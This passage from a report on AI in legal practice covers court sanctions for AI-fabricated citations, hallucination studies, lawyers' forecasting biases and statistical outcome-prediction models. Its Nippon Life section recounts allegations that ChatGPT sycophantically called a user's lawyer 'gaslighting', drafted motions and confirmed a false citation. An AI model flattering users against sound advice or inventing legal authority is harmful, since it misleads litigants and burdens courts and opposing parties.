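| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (federal court, Wyoming, 2025) | 8 citations | Prompt withdrawal, honesty about the cause, payment of the opponent's fees | $5,000 in fines across three lawyers; the one who drafted the filing lost permission to appear in the case |
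| *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission* (state appeals court, 2026) | At least 15 citations and 9 quotations | Detailed explanation and new office procedures | $10,000 fine; the lawyer could file a corrected brief |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (federal court, Oregon, 2025–26) | 15 citations and 11 quotations | No explanation; superficial edits | $110,204.38 in fines and fees; claims dismissed |

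*Green Building* is a useful contrast to *Couvrette* because both came from the same federal district within weeks of each other. NWSidebar uses it to show that a law firm that is open with the court can avoid sanctions. Judge Michael Simon's *Order Resolving Order to Show Cause* dealt with fake citations in a reply brief about attorney fees. The firm also promised to help educate other lawyers about AI, according to Mealey's *Attorney's Remedies Are Sufficient To Avoid AI Misuse Sanctions, Judge Says* (2025). But the brief had only two fake citations, so the judge may have been lenient as much because the error was small as because the firm admitted it.

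*Doiban* is a better comparison because it and *Couvrette* involved similar numbers of false items. Reason (2026) reports that the *Doiban* lawyer's brief also misdescribed real cases. At the *Ringo* prices, the fine would have been at least $16,500, but the court reduced it to $10,000, partly because of the lawyer's explanation and new procedures. The cases also differed in ways other than candor. The *Doiban* lawyer had responded before the court published its prices, and had filed one bad brief rather than three. The *Doiban* court found the problem itself while preparing for oral argument, whereas the brothers in *Couvrette* had run up large legal bills over the false briefs. The two cases support the judges' claim that candor matters, but they don't show how much an apology reduces a fine.

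Some lawyers have filed more false citations while explaining earlier ones. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a federal case in New York, the defendant's lawyer filed a brief in June 2025 full of false citations. Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered him to explain. She wrote in *Opinion and Order* that his response appeared to be AI-generated and contained another false citation. She eventually entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a ruling on its defenses.

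Courts do not always punish dishonesty heavily. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense et al* (2026), a federal court found that Rudy Renfer, then a government lawyer, had knowingly submitted a brief with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. The court noted his lack of candor and his position of trust and said that serious sanctions would ordinarily follow, but it issued only a public reprimand because he had already suffered professional consequences. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, by contrast, the Sixth Circuit fined each lawyer $15,000, according to Vaquill's (2026) list of sanctions.

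England's High Court considered two such cases together in *Ayinde* (2025). In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a claim about emergency housing, and the judges did not accept her explanation. They considered her conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but referred her to her regulator instead. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done, partly with AI tools. The judges referred him to his regulator as well. As in *Couvrette*, a client's AI research apparently reached the court through a lawyer who was supposed to check it.

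### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of these decisions. It listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill's guide to the database (2026). People representing themselves account for 885 of the US cases (59%), and lawyers for 587 (39%). Most of the rest involve other people, such as expert witnesses and judges.

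The total has risen quickly. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gave an earlier figure of 712, with about 90% of the decisions written in 2025. The news report *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) put the total at 1,600 by June 2026, from 35 countries, including 59 cases from Britain. The US cases involving lawyers include only 18 from 2023 and 2024 combined, compared with 207 from 2025 and 361 from the first nine months or so of 2026. In a February 2026 order, the Fifth Circuit cited Charlotin's count of 239 US lawyer cases. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) expressed disbelief at that figure but accepted it after checking the database's rows. Less than eight months after the order, the count was 587, though Vaquill warns that the two counts may use slightly different definitions.

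Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* collects decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing way and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Readers often mistake the total for a number of sanctions, but many of these decisions contain only a warning. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US lawyer cases. The median penalty was $3,000 in the 158 cases with a penalty of more than $1, so *Couvrette* is very unusual.

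The database also cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain fabrications, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. The 361 lawyer cases from 2026 could have come from 36,100 AI-assisted filings, if 1 in 100 reached the database, or from 3.6 million, if 1 in 10,000 did. The increase since 2023 could reflect more use of AI, more careless use, more checking by opponents, or more people sending cases to Charlotin. Similarly, the 59% share for self-represented people could mean that they make more errors per filing than lawyers do, or just that they file more AI-written papers.

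Comparisons between tools are even weaker because the tool is unknown in 466 of the 587 US lawyer cases. In the rest, ChatGPT was identified most often, in about 57 cases, and a product sold to lawyers was identified in roughly 30 to 40. ChatGPT has far more users than any legal product, so these counts do not show that it is the riskier choice. Stanford CIS analyzed lawyers' cases up to October 2025 and found that plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible for 56% and defense lawyers for 31%. The difference could arise because plaintiffs' lawyers check less carefully, use chatbots more, or face opponents with more money to spend on checking.

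The database also leaves out errors that nobody caught. In a Minnesota case that Thiele describes, the opposing lawyer admitted not reviewing the cases in the other side's brief, and the judge objected that courts should not be "the last line of defense". A nonexistent case is fairly easy to catch because a search for it finds nothing, but it is much harder to catch a brief that describes a real case too favorably, because someone has to read the case. Some database entries include both kinds of error. For a November 2025 decision by a British immigration tribunal, Charlotin lists one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones. Misrepresented cases matter more for a client's expectations, since a client who reads in a draft that a real precedent is squarely on their side will think the claim is stronger than it is.

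### How often the tools invent law

Researchers can avoid the problem of a missing denominator by asking a tool a fixed set of questions and counting the bad answers. Matthew Dahl and colleagues did this with general-purpose models in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), asking them specific questions about real federal cases. The share of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models were also poor at predicting which of their own answers were false, and they often accepted mistaken legal assumptions in the questions.

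Companies that sell legal research products responded to this problem with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database of real legal documents and then writes an answer from what it finds. In a study published in 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues tested leading products of this kind. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that the products still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates include not only invented citations but also answers that misstated the law or cited a real source for something it did not support.

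Both tests used systems that developers have since replaced, so the rates should not guide anyone choosing a product in late 2026. But courts have continued to find errors in work done with legal AI products. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a product from the owner of the legal database Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies.

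Even a low error rate can matter in a long document. If 1% of a tool's citations are false and the errors are independent, a brief with 30 citations has a 26% chance of containing at least one false citation. A lawyer can remove that risk by looking up all 30 in an afternoon, but looking up citations doesn't check the tool's forecasts.

### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in federal court in Chicago over advice the chatbot allegedly gave a woman about her own case. The account of the conversations below relies on allegations in Nippon's complaint.

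Graciela Dela Torre had sued Nippon after it stopped paying her disability benefits. She settled in January 2024, accepting a payment and giving up all related claims, and the court closed the case permanently. A year later she told her lawyer she wanted to reopen it. He replied that she had signed a release and the case could not be reopened. Nippon alleges that Dela Torre then uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was, and that his reply had invalidated her feelings and deflected responsibility.

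Dela Torre fired her lawyers and represented herself. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT proposed legal grounds for reopening the case and drafted the motion, and that she then filed 21 more. In February 2025 the judge refused to reopen the case, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason" to do so. Dela Torre had meanwhile sued two other companies, and she now added Nippon to that lawsuit. By Nippon's count, she has since filed 44 motions and similar requests in that case, plus 14 requests for the judge to accept facts without proof.

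If the allegations are true, her lawyer gave her the kind of accurate, unwelcome advice that Rule 2.1 requires, and a chatbot's answer led her to disbelieve it. That answer would be consistent with sycophancy, a model's tendency to adjust its answers toward what the user believes or wants, which researchers have studied in controlled experiments. However, a single conversation described by an opponent in litigation is weak evidence that the tendency is common.

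Nippon also uses a citation as evidence that ChatGPT was behind the filings. One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway* as a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina about an arbitration clause. Nippon could find no such decision. When it asked ChatGPT about *Carr v. Gateway*, ChatGPT replied with a summary and the same false citation. There is a real *Carr v. Gateway*, a 2011 Illinois Supreme Court decision that also concerns arbitration, so the false citation seems to combine a real name and subject with the wrong court and year. A quick search for the name alone could therefore have reassured Dela Torre, and so could asking ChatGPT, as in *Mata*.

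The suit claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract, helped Dela Torre abuse the court process, and practiced law without a license. Nippon seeks $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*. For the contract claim, Nippon must show that OpenAI intentionally induced Dela Torre to break the agreement. Nippon's own timeline makes this harder to prove, because Dela Torre told her lawyer she wanted to challenge the settlement four days before the alleged conversation. Nippon argues that ChatGPT reinforced that wish and supplied the motion she used to act on it.

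OpenAI asked the judge in May 2026 to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practice law, as The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) reports. It also argued that Nippon should direct its complaint at the people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions. The request is the latest development listed in Law360's news log for the case, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). Nippon alleges that in October 2025, after most of these events, OpenAI changed its terms to prohibit using ChatGPT to provide tailored legal advice.

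Dela Torre's conversations came to light because she filed dozens of papers against an insurer that could afford to investigate them. Most bad advice would leave much less evidence. If an assistant tells a plaintiff with a 45% chance of winning that the chance is 70%, and the plaintiff rejects a good offer and loses at trial, the court file will look like that of any other lost case. If it tells someone with a good claim that the claim is hopeless, that person may never sue, and there would be no court file.

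Some of these conversations may be disclosed in other ways. Fortune reports that a judge in Manhattan ruled that a defendant had given up attorney-client privilege, the right to keep legal advice confidential, by using a general-purpose chatbot to help prepare his case. Opponents may therefore be able to obtain more chat records, and some of those will contain forecasts. But the records will come only from disputes in which the parties fight over them, and measuring an assistant's calibration requires its forecasts for a large and representative set of cases, including the ones that settled quietly.

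## Follow-up studies of lawyers' own predictions

The conduct rules do not require lawyers to compare their forecasts with results, but researchers have made that comparison for some lawyers. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues recruited lawyers at training seminars and by telephone for what was then the largest study of its kind in the United States. Each lawyer picked a case due for trial within six to 12 months, gave it a code name, set a minimum goal, and stated the probability of achieving "this outcome or something better". After the case ended, the researchers telephoned to ask the outcome and compared it with the original goal. Of the 481 cases they could follow to the end, 59% settled and 31% went to trial.

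On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of reaching their goals, and 57% of them did. The errors were larger at the extremes. Lawyers who estimated 45% or less gave an average estimate of 27% but succeeded 48% of the time. Estimates from 46% to 65% were close to the results. More than half of the lawyers gave estimates above 65%, and this group was overconfident. UCI News reports that those who said 86% or more reached their goals only 70% of the time.

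The estimates contained some information, since the most confident lawyers succeeded more often than the least confident. But stated confidence rose by at least 59 percentage points between the lowest band and the highest, while success rose by only 22. A rough calculation from the published averages and test statistics puts the lawyers' Brier score at about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% in every case.

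Random error could explain some of this without wishful thinking. If lawyers' estimates contain random errors, the highest ones will tend to be too high and the lowest too low, even when nobody is biased. But random error would not push the average estimate above the success rate, and the researchers found that the seven-point gap between the two was very unlikely to be due to chance.

The gap also depended on which side the lawyer represented:

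| Lawyers for | Number | Average estimate | Reached the goal | Later said they had reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiffs | 182 | 65% | 52% | 60% |
| Civil defendants | 155 | 65% | 63% | 70% |
| Prosecution | 79 | 73% | 67% | 77% |
| Criminal defendants | 65 | 50% | 44% | 60% |
| All | 481 | 64% | 57% | 66% |

Civil plaintiffs' lawyers and civil defense lawyers were equally confident, but the plaintiffs' lawyers overestimated their chances by more than 13 percentage points. The difference between the defense lawyers' predictions and their results was small enough to be due to chance. The two groups' success rates add up to more than 100% partly because a settlement can satisfy both sides. If the plaintiff's lawyer wants at least $50,000 and the defendant's lawyer wants to pay no more than $90,000, both succeed if the case settles for $70,000. These success rates therefore can't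 be compared with the share of plaintiffs recorded as winning in court files.

Because the lawyers set their own goals, the study also cannot distinguish lawyers who were too optimistic about what a court would do from those who judged the court correctly but set too ambitious a goal. Either mistake could mislead a client, but only the first is an error about the strength of the case.

The researchers also got results from only 481 of the 859 lawyers they interviewed, mostly because courts postponed 331 of the trials until after the study ended. Postponed cases may differ from the others, but it is hard to say in which direction. If the missing lawyers were as confident as the rest, about 74% would have had to succeed to close the overall gap. That seems unlikely given the 57% success rate among the others, though the missing cases could easily make the true gap somewhat larger or smaller.

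### Experience, memory and reasons for doubt

More experienced lawyers were no better calibrated. Lawyers with ten or fewer years in practice gave an average estimate of 65% and succeeded 57% of the time, while those with more than ten years gave 63% and succeeded 55% of the time. Years in practice are a crude measure of expertise, because a veteran may have picked an unfamiliar kind of case. An earlier Dutch study of criminal lawyers, by Marijke Malsch, found that specialists were better calibrated than general practitioners. In the American study, women were better calibrated than men. Women gave an average estimate of 65% and succeeded 64% of the time, while men gave 64% and succeeded 55% of the time. But the study included only 99 women, and the difference in success rates could be due to chance.

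Faulty memory may be one reason that lawyers learn so little from experience. When researchers interviewed the lawyers again without reminding them of their original goals, 66% said they had reached them, but only 57% had. Judged by those recollections, the lawyers' predictions had been slightly underconfident. Two-thirds of the 208 who missed their goals were pleased with the outcome anyway. Lawyers who remember their cases this way have no obvious reason to lower their estimates.

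Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also tested a way to reduce overconfidence. They asked 212 of the lawyers to list reasons they might fail before giving an estimate, and compared them with 269 who weren't asked to. The average estimate was 64.3% in both groups, and the confident lawyers in both were equally overconfident. Those who gave reasons mostly mentioned weak facts or unpredictable judges and juries. Only 3% first named a lawyer's skill, preparation or experience, and 18 lawyers gave no reason.

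### Whether taking a side causes the bias

A follow-up study of real lawyers cannot show why they are overconfident. Lawyers choose their clients, and one who is too optimistic about a case is more likely to take it. Experimenters can remove this problem by giving everyone the same file and assigning sides at random. Any systematic difference between the two sides' predictions must then come from the assignment, even if nobody knows the right answer.

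*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes and builds on an experiment that George Loewenstein and colleagues ran in 1993 with 80 undergraduates and 80 law students. The students read about a motorcycle accident in which the injured rider wanted $100,000, and they predicted what a judge would award. Those playing the rider predicted $14,527 more on average than those playing the driver, a difference of nearly half the actual award of $30,560. Each side also remembered more of the arguments in its own favor. The students then negotiated in pairs, and pairs whose predictions were further apart were more likely to fail to settle. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of this research, attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information.

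Those students played the parties, who have money at stake. A lawyer argues for someone else and might be more detached. *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?* (Eigen and Listokin, 2012) tested this by surveying students after practice appeals at four US law schools. The students overwhelmingly thought that the law favored the side they had been assigned. The more overconfident students did worse in advocacy, as judged by their writing instructors, which counts against a defense lawyers might make, that such a belief is useful in court. But this is only a correlation, and weaker students may have been worse at both judging the law and arguing the case.

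The students in that study had typically spent more than 30 hours on their cases. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) found a large bias after 40 minutes or less. Its 391 law students held mock Supreme Court arguments in an insider-trading case, with randomly assigned roles as the government's lawyer, the defendant's lawyer or a justice. Afterward, 50% of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with 20% of the defendant's lawyers and 40% of the justices. Spamann notes that this 30-point difference between the two sides' lawyers would arise even if 70% of the students were unaffected by their roles.

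Some students first read a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. The two sides differed by 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it. The sample was too small to rule out a sizable benefit, but there is no good evidence of one.

Listing weaknesses has worked better in experiments than it did with real lawyers. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students, who bargained in pairs while legal fees mounted. Before bargaining, 23 of the pairs read that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their case, and then listed the weaknesses in their own. One of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 9 of the other 26. Stark and Milyavsky gave an updated version of the file to 468 law students, who played the lawyers. The table compares the gaps between the two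 sides' predictions of the award.

| Experiment | Gap without a remedy | Standardized gap | Gap after listing weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) | $14,527 | 0.42 | Not tested |
| Babcock and colleagues (1997) | $21,783 | 0.76 | $4,676 |
| Stark and Milyavsky (2019) | $8,172 | 0.24 | None in the expected direction |

The standardized gap is the difference divided by the typical spread of the predictions, which makes the experiments easier to compare. The 2019 gap was small enough that it might be due to chance. Those students showed a clearer bias when asked what settlement would be fair. That gap was about $16,000, and listing weaknesses barely reduced it.

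Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that the remedy failed with practicing lawyers because they care more about real cases than students do about invented ones. Unlike the students, the lawyers also received no warning that people tend to overlook their own weaknesses. But a warning alone is probably not enough. In earlier work that Babcock and colleagues describe, people who learned about the bias expected to find it in their opponents but not in themselves.

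The experiments also measured agreement between the two sides, which is different from accuracy. If one side predicts $60,000 and the other $40,000, both can move to $50,000 and still be far from an award of $30,560. Together, the experiments are good evidence that taking a side is enough to bias a prediction, but weak evidence about the size of the bias in practice, because the participants were students doing short exercises without real clients.

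### Rejected settlement offers

Researchers can also look for bad forecasts in the settlement offers that lawyers and clients reject. *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) examined 2,054 California civil cases in which settlement talks had failed. It counted a "decision error" whenever a party rejected an offer and then did no better at trial or in arbitration. Plaintiffs made such errors in 61% of cases, at an average cost of $43,100, and defendants in 24%, at an average cost of $1.14 million.

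A sensible decision can still turn out badly, so these figures are weaker evidence of bad judgment than they are often taken to be. Suppose a plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning $200,000, a trial would cost $20,000, and the defendant offers $50,000. Going to trial is worth $60,000 on average after costs, so rejecting the offer makes sense financially, even though it would count as an error 60% of the time.

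In the California data, awards averaged about $536,000, compared with about $112,000 for defendants' final offers and $667,000 for plaintiffs' final demands. Before legal costs, each side therefore did better on average than if it had accepted the other's last proposal. An error rate of 61% is thus compatible with profitable decisions overall, but the averages don't show that most parties chose well, because large awards dominate them.

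The study also leaves out every case that settled, and lawyers and clients who settle may be better forecasters. Some parties had goals other than money. The mediator Jeff Trueman notes that some lawyers whose choices count as errors would take the same cases to trial again.

The patterns across cases are more informative than the overall error rate. Kiser and colleagues found that the type of case and other circumstances mattered more than the lawyer's experience, which fits the follow-up study. Plaintiffs' error rates ranged from 42% in disputes over government takings of property, of which there were few, to 81% in medical malpractice cases. The rate in contract cases was 44%. Rates were high where lawyers commonly work for a share of the winnings, and Kiser and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may be part of the reason. They cite a 1998 manuscript by three of the four researchers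 behind the 2010 study, in which lawyers paid this way were as confident as others but won 42% of their cases, compared with 56% overall. The manuscript and the 2010 study may share some cases, so they should not count as independent support.

### Lawyers as a baseline for AI

Lawyers' estimates are a poor standard of truth, so a developer training an AI legal assistant to forecast outcomes needs the results of the cases. An assistant trained to match the lawyers in the 2010 study would learn to give chances of around 90% for goals that lawyers reach 70% of the time. Adding more experienced lawyers to the panel would not fix this, and neither, on the available evidence, would asking them to list their doubts first.

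Outperforming lawyers is also a low standard, since a program that always answered "50%" would have had a slightly better Brier score than the lawyers in the study. An assistant that ranks cases well and outperforms lawyers can still cost clients money. If clients win 75% of the cases to which it gives a 90% chance, it has done better than the most confident lawyers did, but a client who relied on the 90% could turn down a good settlement offer.

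A fair comparison would require the lawyer and the assistant to forecast the same result in the same case on the same day. The lawyer may have met the witnesses and may know what the client would accept, so giving the assistant only the complaint would test its access to information as much as its judgment. If it had only the client's account, it would see the dispute from one side, as the lawyer does. Researchers have also looked for the resulting bias in language models.

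Whoever runs the contest should record each forecast, and what counts as success, before the case ends. If the 2010 researchers had relied on the lawyers' memories, they would have concluded that the lawyers were slightly too modest.

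## Statistical models tested on court files

Researchers have to wait for a case to end before they can test a lawyer's forecast, but they can test a statistical model on cases that have already ended if they hide everything that came after the forecast date. Lera and colleagues did this with a random sample of 102,721 US civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in state and federal courts in 12 states. The cases contained 835,190 filings and court orders and covered seven areas of law, including injury claims, contracts, employment and intellectual property.

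The researchers treated every document as a moment when a client might ask about the odds, so a case with ten documents produced ten forecasts. A language model answered a fixed list of questions about each document, such as who was suing whom and what had happened to any motion to dismiss, and wrote a short summary. Other software then found the earlier cases with the most similar files and recorded how often plaintiffs had won them. It also looked up the records of the judge and the law firms in similar cases. The forecasting model turned all this information into probabilities of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement. It consisted of hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it.

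To keep later information out, the researchers removed the document recording each case's result and everything filed on or after the date of that document. They compared each case only with cases that had ended before it began. They trained the model on the 80% of cases that began earliest and tested it on the 20,545 that began latest, much as a law firm would use old cases to advise on new ones.

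### How often the forecasts were right

The model's top prediction was correct for 61% of the test documents. Always predicting a settlement, the most common outcome, would have been correct for 45%. A version of the model given only basic facts, such as the court, the type of dispute, the kinds of parties and the status of motions, was correct for 58%, so these facts accounted for most of the improvement. In the full model, plaintiffs' win rates in similar cases carried the most weight, while the records of judges and law firms added little.

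The model was much more reliable when it assigned a high probability to an outcome. Forecasts that gave a plaintiff win more than a 90% chance were right for 97% of documents, and equally confident forecasts of a loss were right for 95%. But only about one document in 20 received such a confident forecast. In the middle of the probability range, the model was right about half the time. Its predictions of a win were right 77% of the time, but it identified only 40% of the documents from cases that plaintiffs went on to win.

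Lera and colleagues describe their forecasts as calibrated but report no Brier score or expected calibration error. They instead report how often the model's top choice was right at different predicted chances of a plaintiff win. If the model gives a case a 30% chance of a plaintiff win, 10% of a loss and 60% of a settlement, its top choice is right when the case settles. High accuracy on such cases would not show that plaintiffs win 30% of them.

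The two measures are the same for the most confident forecasts. When the forecast chance of a win is above 90%, a win is always the top choice, so the 97% is also the share of documents from cases that plaintiffs won. The average forecast in that group cannot exceed 100%, so it was at most three percentage points too high. For losses, the limit is five points. The most confident lawyers in the 2010 follow-up study overestimated their chances by at least 16 points, but the comparison is rough because those lawyers set their own goals and all their cases were heading for trial.

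These percentages also count documents rather than cases, and the test cases averaged seven documents. All the forecasts in one case share the same result, so a case with 40 documents counts 40 times. The percentages therefore reflect the typical client's situation less well than a count of cases would.

A client could also misunderstand a confident forecast of a loss. The researchers counted settlements recorded only as dismissals as losses, so some of the plaintiffs who "lost" had been paid. There may be many such plaintiffs, since only 34% of the cases ended in a recorded settlement, compared with a settlement rate of about two-thirds in an earlier study of two federal districts. An assistant that used such a forecast to tell a client "you have a 95% chance of getting nothing" would be too pessimistic, and could persuade the client to drop a claim that the defendant would have paid to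 settle.

The model also did worse in unfamiliar courts. When the researchers trained it on some states and tested it on others, its accuracy fell to 54%.

### Why a longer file did not help

One might expect forecasts to become firmer as the two sides file their arguments and the judge rules on motions. To check, Lera and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

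Here the $p_i$ are the probabilities of the three outcomes. Entropy is 0 when the model gives one outcome a 100% chance and about 1.10 when it gives each outcome a one-third chance. A forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of 0.80.

The earliest documents had an average entropy of about 0.77 and the latest about 0.88, so the forecasts seemed to get worse with time. The main reason is that easy cases end sooner. If a court has 50 easy cases with an entropy of 0.6 and 50 hard ones with an entropy of 0.9, the average is 0.75. Once the easy cases have ended, the average rises to 0.9, even though no forecast has changed. When the researchers compared cases with the same final number of documents, average entropy stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84 throughout.

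This explains why the forecasts did not get worse, but not why they failed to improve. The public file may leave out what matters most, such as how a witness will come across or what each side privately knows. Or the law may not settle some disputes. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Individual forecasts can change a great deal even when the average stays flat, so a client should still ask for a new estimate after an important ruling.

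Extra information helped most where the outcome was already fairly clear. The researchers sorted the test documents into 15 groups by uncertainty and compared the full model with the basic one. In the clearest group, the two models disagreed on only 3% of documents, and the full model was right in 90% of those disagreements. In the most uncertain group, they disagreed on 45% of documents, and the full model did no better than the basic one. The more elaborate model therefore helps least in hard cases, where clients most need advice.

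Disputes in business and corporate law, intellectual property, and property were the hardest to predict, and injury claims and other torts were by far the easiest. Cases with a corporation on either side were harder to predict than those between individuals, and federal cases were harder than state ones. State courts handle many routine claims, often brought by companies against people without lawyers. Lera and colleagues warn that accurate forecasts of such cases may mostly help the companies.

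### Forecasting the Supreme Court

For the US Supreme Court term that began in 2002, Theodore Ruger and colleagues compared a simple algorithm's predictions with those of 83 legal experts. The algorithm used six facts about each case and predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 59% for the experts' individual predictions. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) extended the approach to about 28,000 decisions between 1816 and 2015, using only data available before each one. Their model correctly predicted about 70% of case outcomes and 72% of individual justices' votes.

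For the modern Supreme Court, accuracy in the low 70s is only a modest improvement over always predicting a win for the side asking the Court to overturn a decision. The justices choose which cases to hear and tend to choose decisions they want to overturn. Feldman (2026) notes in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* that the side seeking to overturn the decision has historically won at least 66% of the time.

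*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) presents a newer model, a version of the open language model Llama 3.1 with extra training on about 14 years of Supreme Court cases. For each case, it uses the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of the oral argument, where the justices question both sides. It estimates each justice's chance of voting to reverse the lower court, and a simulation combines these estimates into a probability that the Court will reverse. Stiglitz tested the model on the term that began in October 2024, which was not used in the training, and reran older methods on the same term.

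| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| The same model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| Human crowd | About 80% | 76% |
| Katz and colleagues' method, using only facts known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| "Reverse" every time | 65% | 73% |

The human crowd came from FantasySCOTUS, a public prediction contest. The crowd predicted justices' votes more accurately than the model did, but case outcomes less accurately. Its members had the advantage of being able to read press commentary and change their predictions until the decision came out, whereas the model could use only information available by the end of oral argument.

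The model predicted 46 of the 56 test cases correctly (82%), while always predicting "reverse" would have been correct in 41. With so few cases, a model whose long-run accuracy was anywhere between about 70% and 90% could easily have scored 82%. The crowd's accuracy fell from 83% to 76% between one term and the next, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). One term is therefore too little evidence that the model is better than the crowd.

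Without the oral argument, the model got 40 cases right, one fewer than always predicting "reverse" would have. By the time of the argument, the parties have paid for most of the appeal. A client deciding whether to ask the Court to hear a case would therefore have learned little from the model's predictions. Oral arguments can also mislead people. In *Chatrie v. United States*, which Feldman describes, a news agency reported after the argument that the Court seemed inclined to permit police use of certain phone-location warrants. The Court later ruled 6–3 that obtaining the defendant's location records was a search.

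Unlike most earlier work on the Court, Stiglitz reports calibration. The model's Brier score was 0.17 for votes and 0.16 for cases. The article compares the vote score with 0.35, the score for predicting reversal with certainty every time, which is a weak baseline. Assigning every vote the term's actual reversal rate of 65% would have scored 0.23, and the same approach to cases would have scored 0.20. The model also beats these base-rate forecasts, but by a smaller margin.

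For votes, the ECE was 0.058 over ten bands, so the stated probabilities were off by about six percentage points on average. But up to nine votes come from the same case and tend to be correlated, so the 501 votes provide much less evidence than 501 independent votes would. There were too few cases for ten bands; with three, the ECE for cases was 0.09.

Whenever the model was at least 75% confident, it was right. A calibrated forecaster should be wrong in some such cases, so the model may have been slightly too cautious there, or lucky. Most of its mistakes were in cases where the Court upheld the lower court. It missed eight of those 15 decisions, including five of the six unanimous ones. Stiglitz suggests that when a case offers few clues, the model relies on the Court's tendency to reverse. A client who had won in the lower court would have had good reason to ask how much of the forecast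 was based on that tendency rather than on the case itself.

### Cases that reach a decision are not typical

Prediction models are trained on court records, but the disputes that end in a decision differ from those that settle. Priest and Klein explained why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Their model places all possible injury cases on a line according to how careless the defendant was, and the legal standard is a point on that line. Both sides know the standard, but each estimates the defendant's position with some error.

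Klerman and Lee (2025) give an example in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. If the plaintiff places the case exactly at the legal standard, and the defendant's estimate is lower by one standard deviation of the estimation error, the plaintiff sees a 50% chance of winning and the defendant puts that chance at 16%. If the plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations below the standard, and the defendant's is again one lower, the plaintiff puts that chance at 2.2% and the defendant puts it at 0.1%. The same disagreement about the facts produces a gap of 34 percentage points in the close case and about two in the very weak one.

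On a $200,000 claim, those gaps are worth $68,000 in the close case and about $4,200 in the hopeless one. If settling would save the two sides $40,000 between them, the hopeless case settles and the close one goes to trial. Claims that are almost sure to succeed should settle for the same reason, so close cases should make up an unusually large share of trials.

Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials when both sides have the same amount at stake and can predict results very accurately. Klerman and Lee find only modest support for this. Nearly all the studies that check find some other rate, though few of them properly test the prediction under those conditions. The broader claim, that tried cases are not a random sample, has much stronger support.

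Some of the best evidence comes from medical malpractice. David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts review claim files to judge whether a medical error had occurred. Only 10% of the claims that involved an error went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. If half of 1,000 claims involved an error, those rates would produce 50 trials with an error and 115 without. Errors would then be present in 30% of the trials but 50% of all the claims, so a model trained only on the trials would probably be too pessimistic about a new patient's claim.

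The effect is not always in that direction. In the thirteenth century, judges began sending private prosecutions to juries even when the parties had settled. The juries convicted 37% of the defendants who had settled and 82% of those who had not. A study of New York City cases found almost no difference between settlements and the expected value of trial awards. A developer therefore cannot correct a model with a standard adjustment and needs data on settled cases of the same kind.

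Lera and colleagues reduce this problem by treating settlement as an outcome, though their data still leave out disputes that ended before anyone sued. Their results also complicate the idea that lopsided cases settle. Only about a quarter of the documents with the clearest forecasts came from cases that settled, compared with more than half of those with low to intermediate uncertainty. Some lopsided cases end without a settlement because a defendant with no defense never responds and the plaintiff wins by default, or because a judge dismisses a very weak claim. The researchers' measure of uncertainty also accounts for part of the pattern, because the model's near-certain forecasts were mostly of wins and losses.

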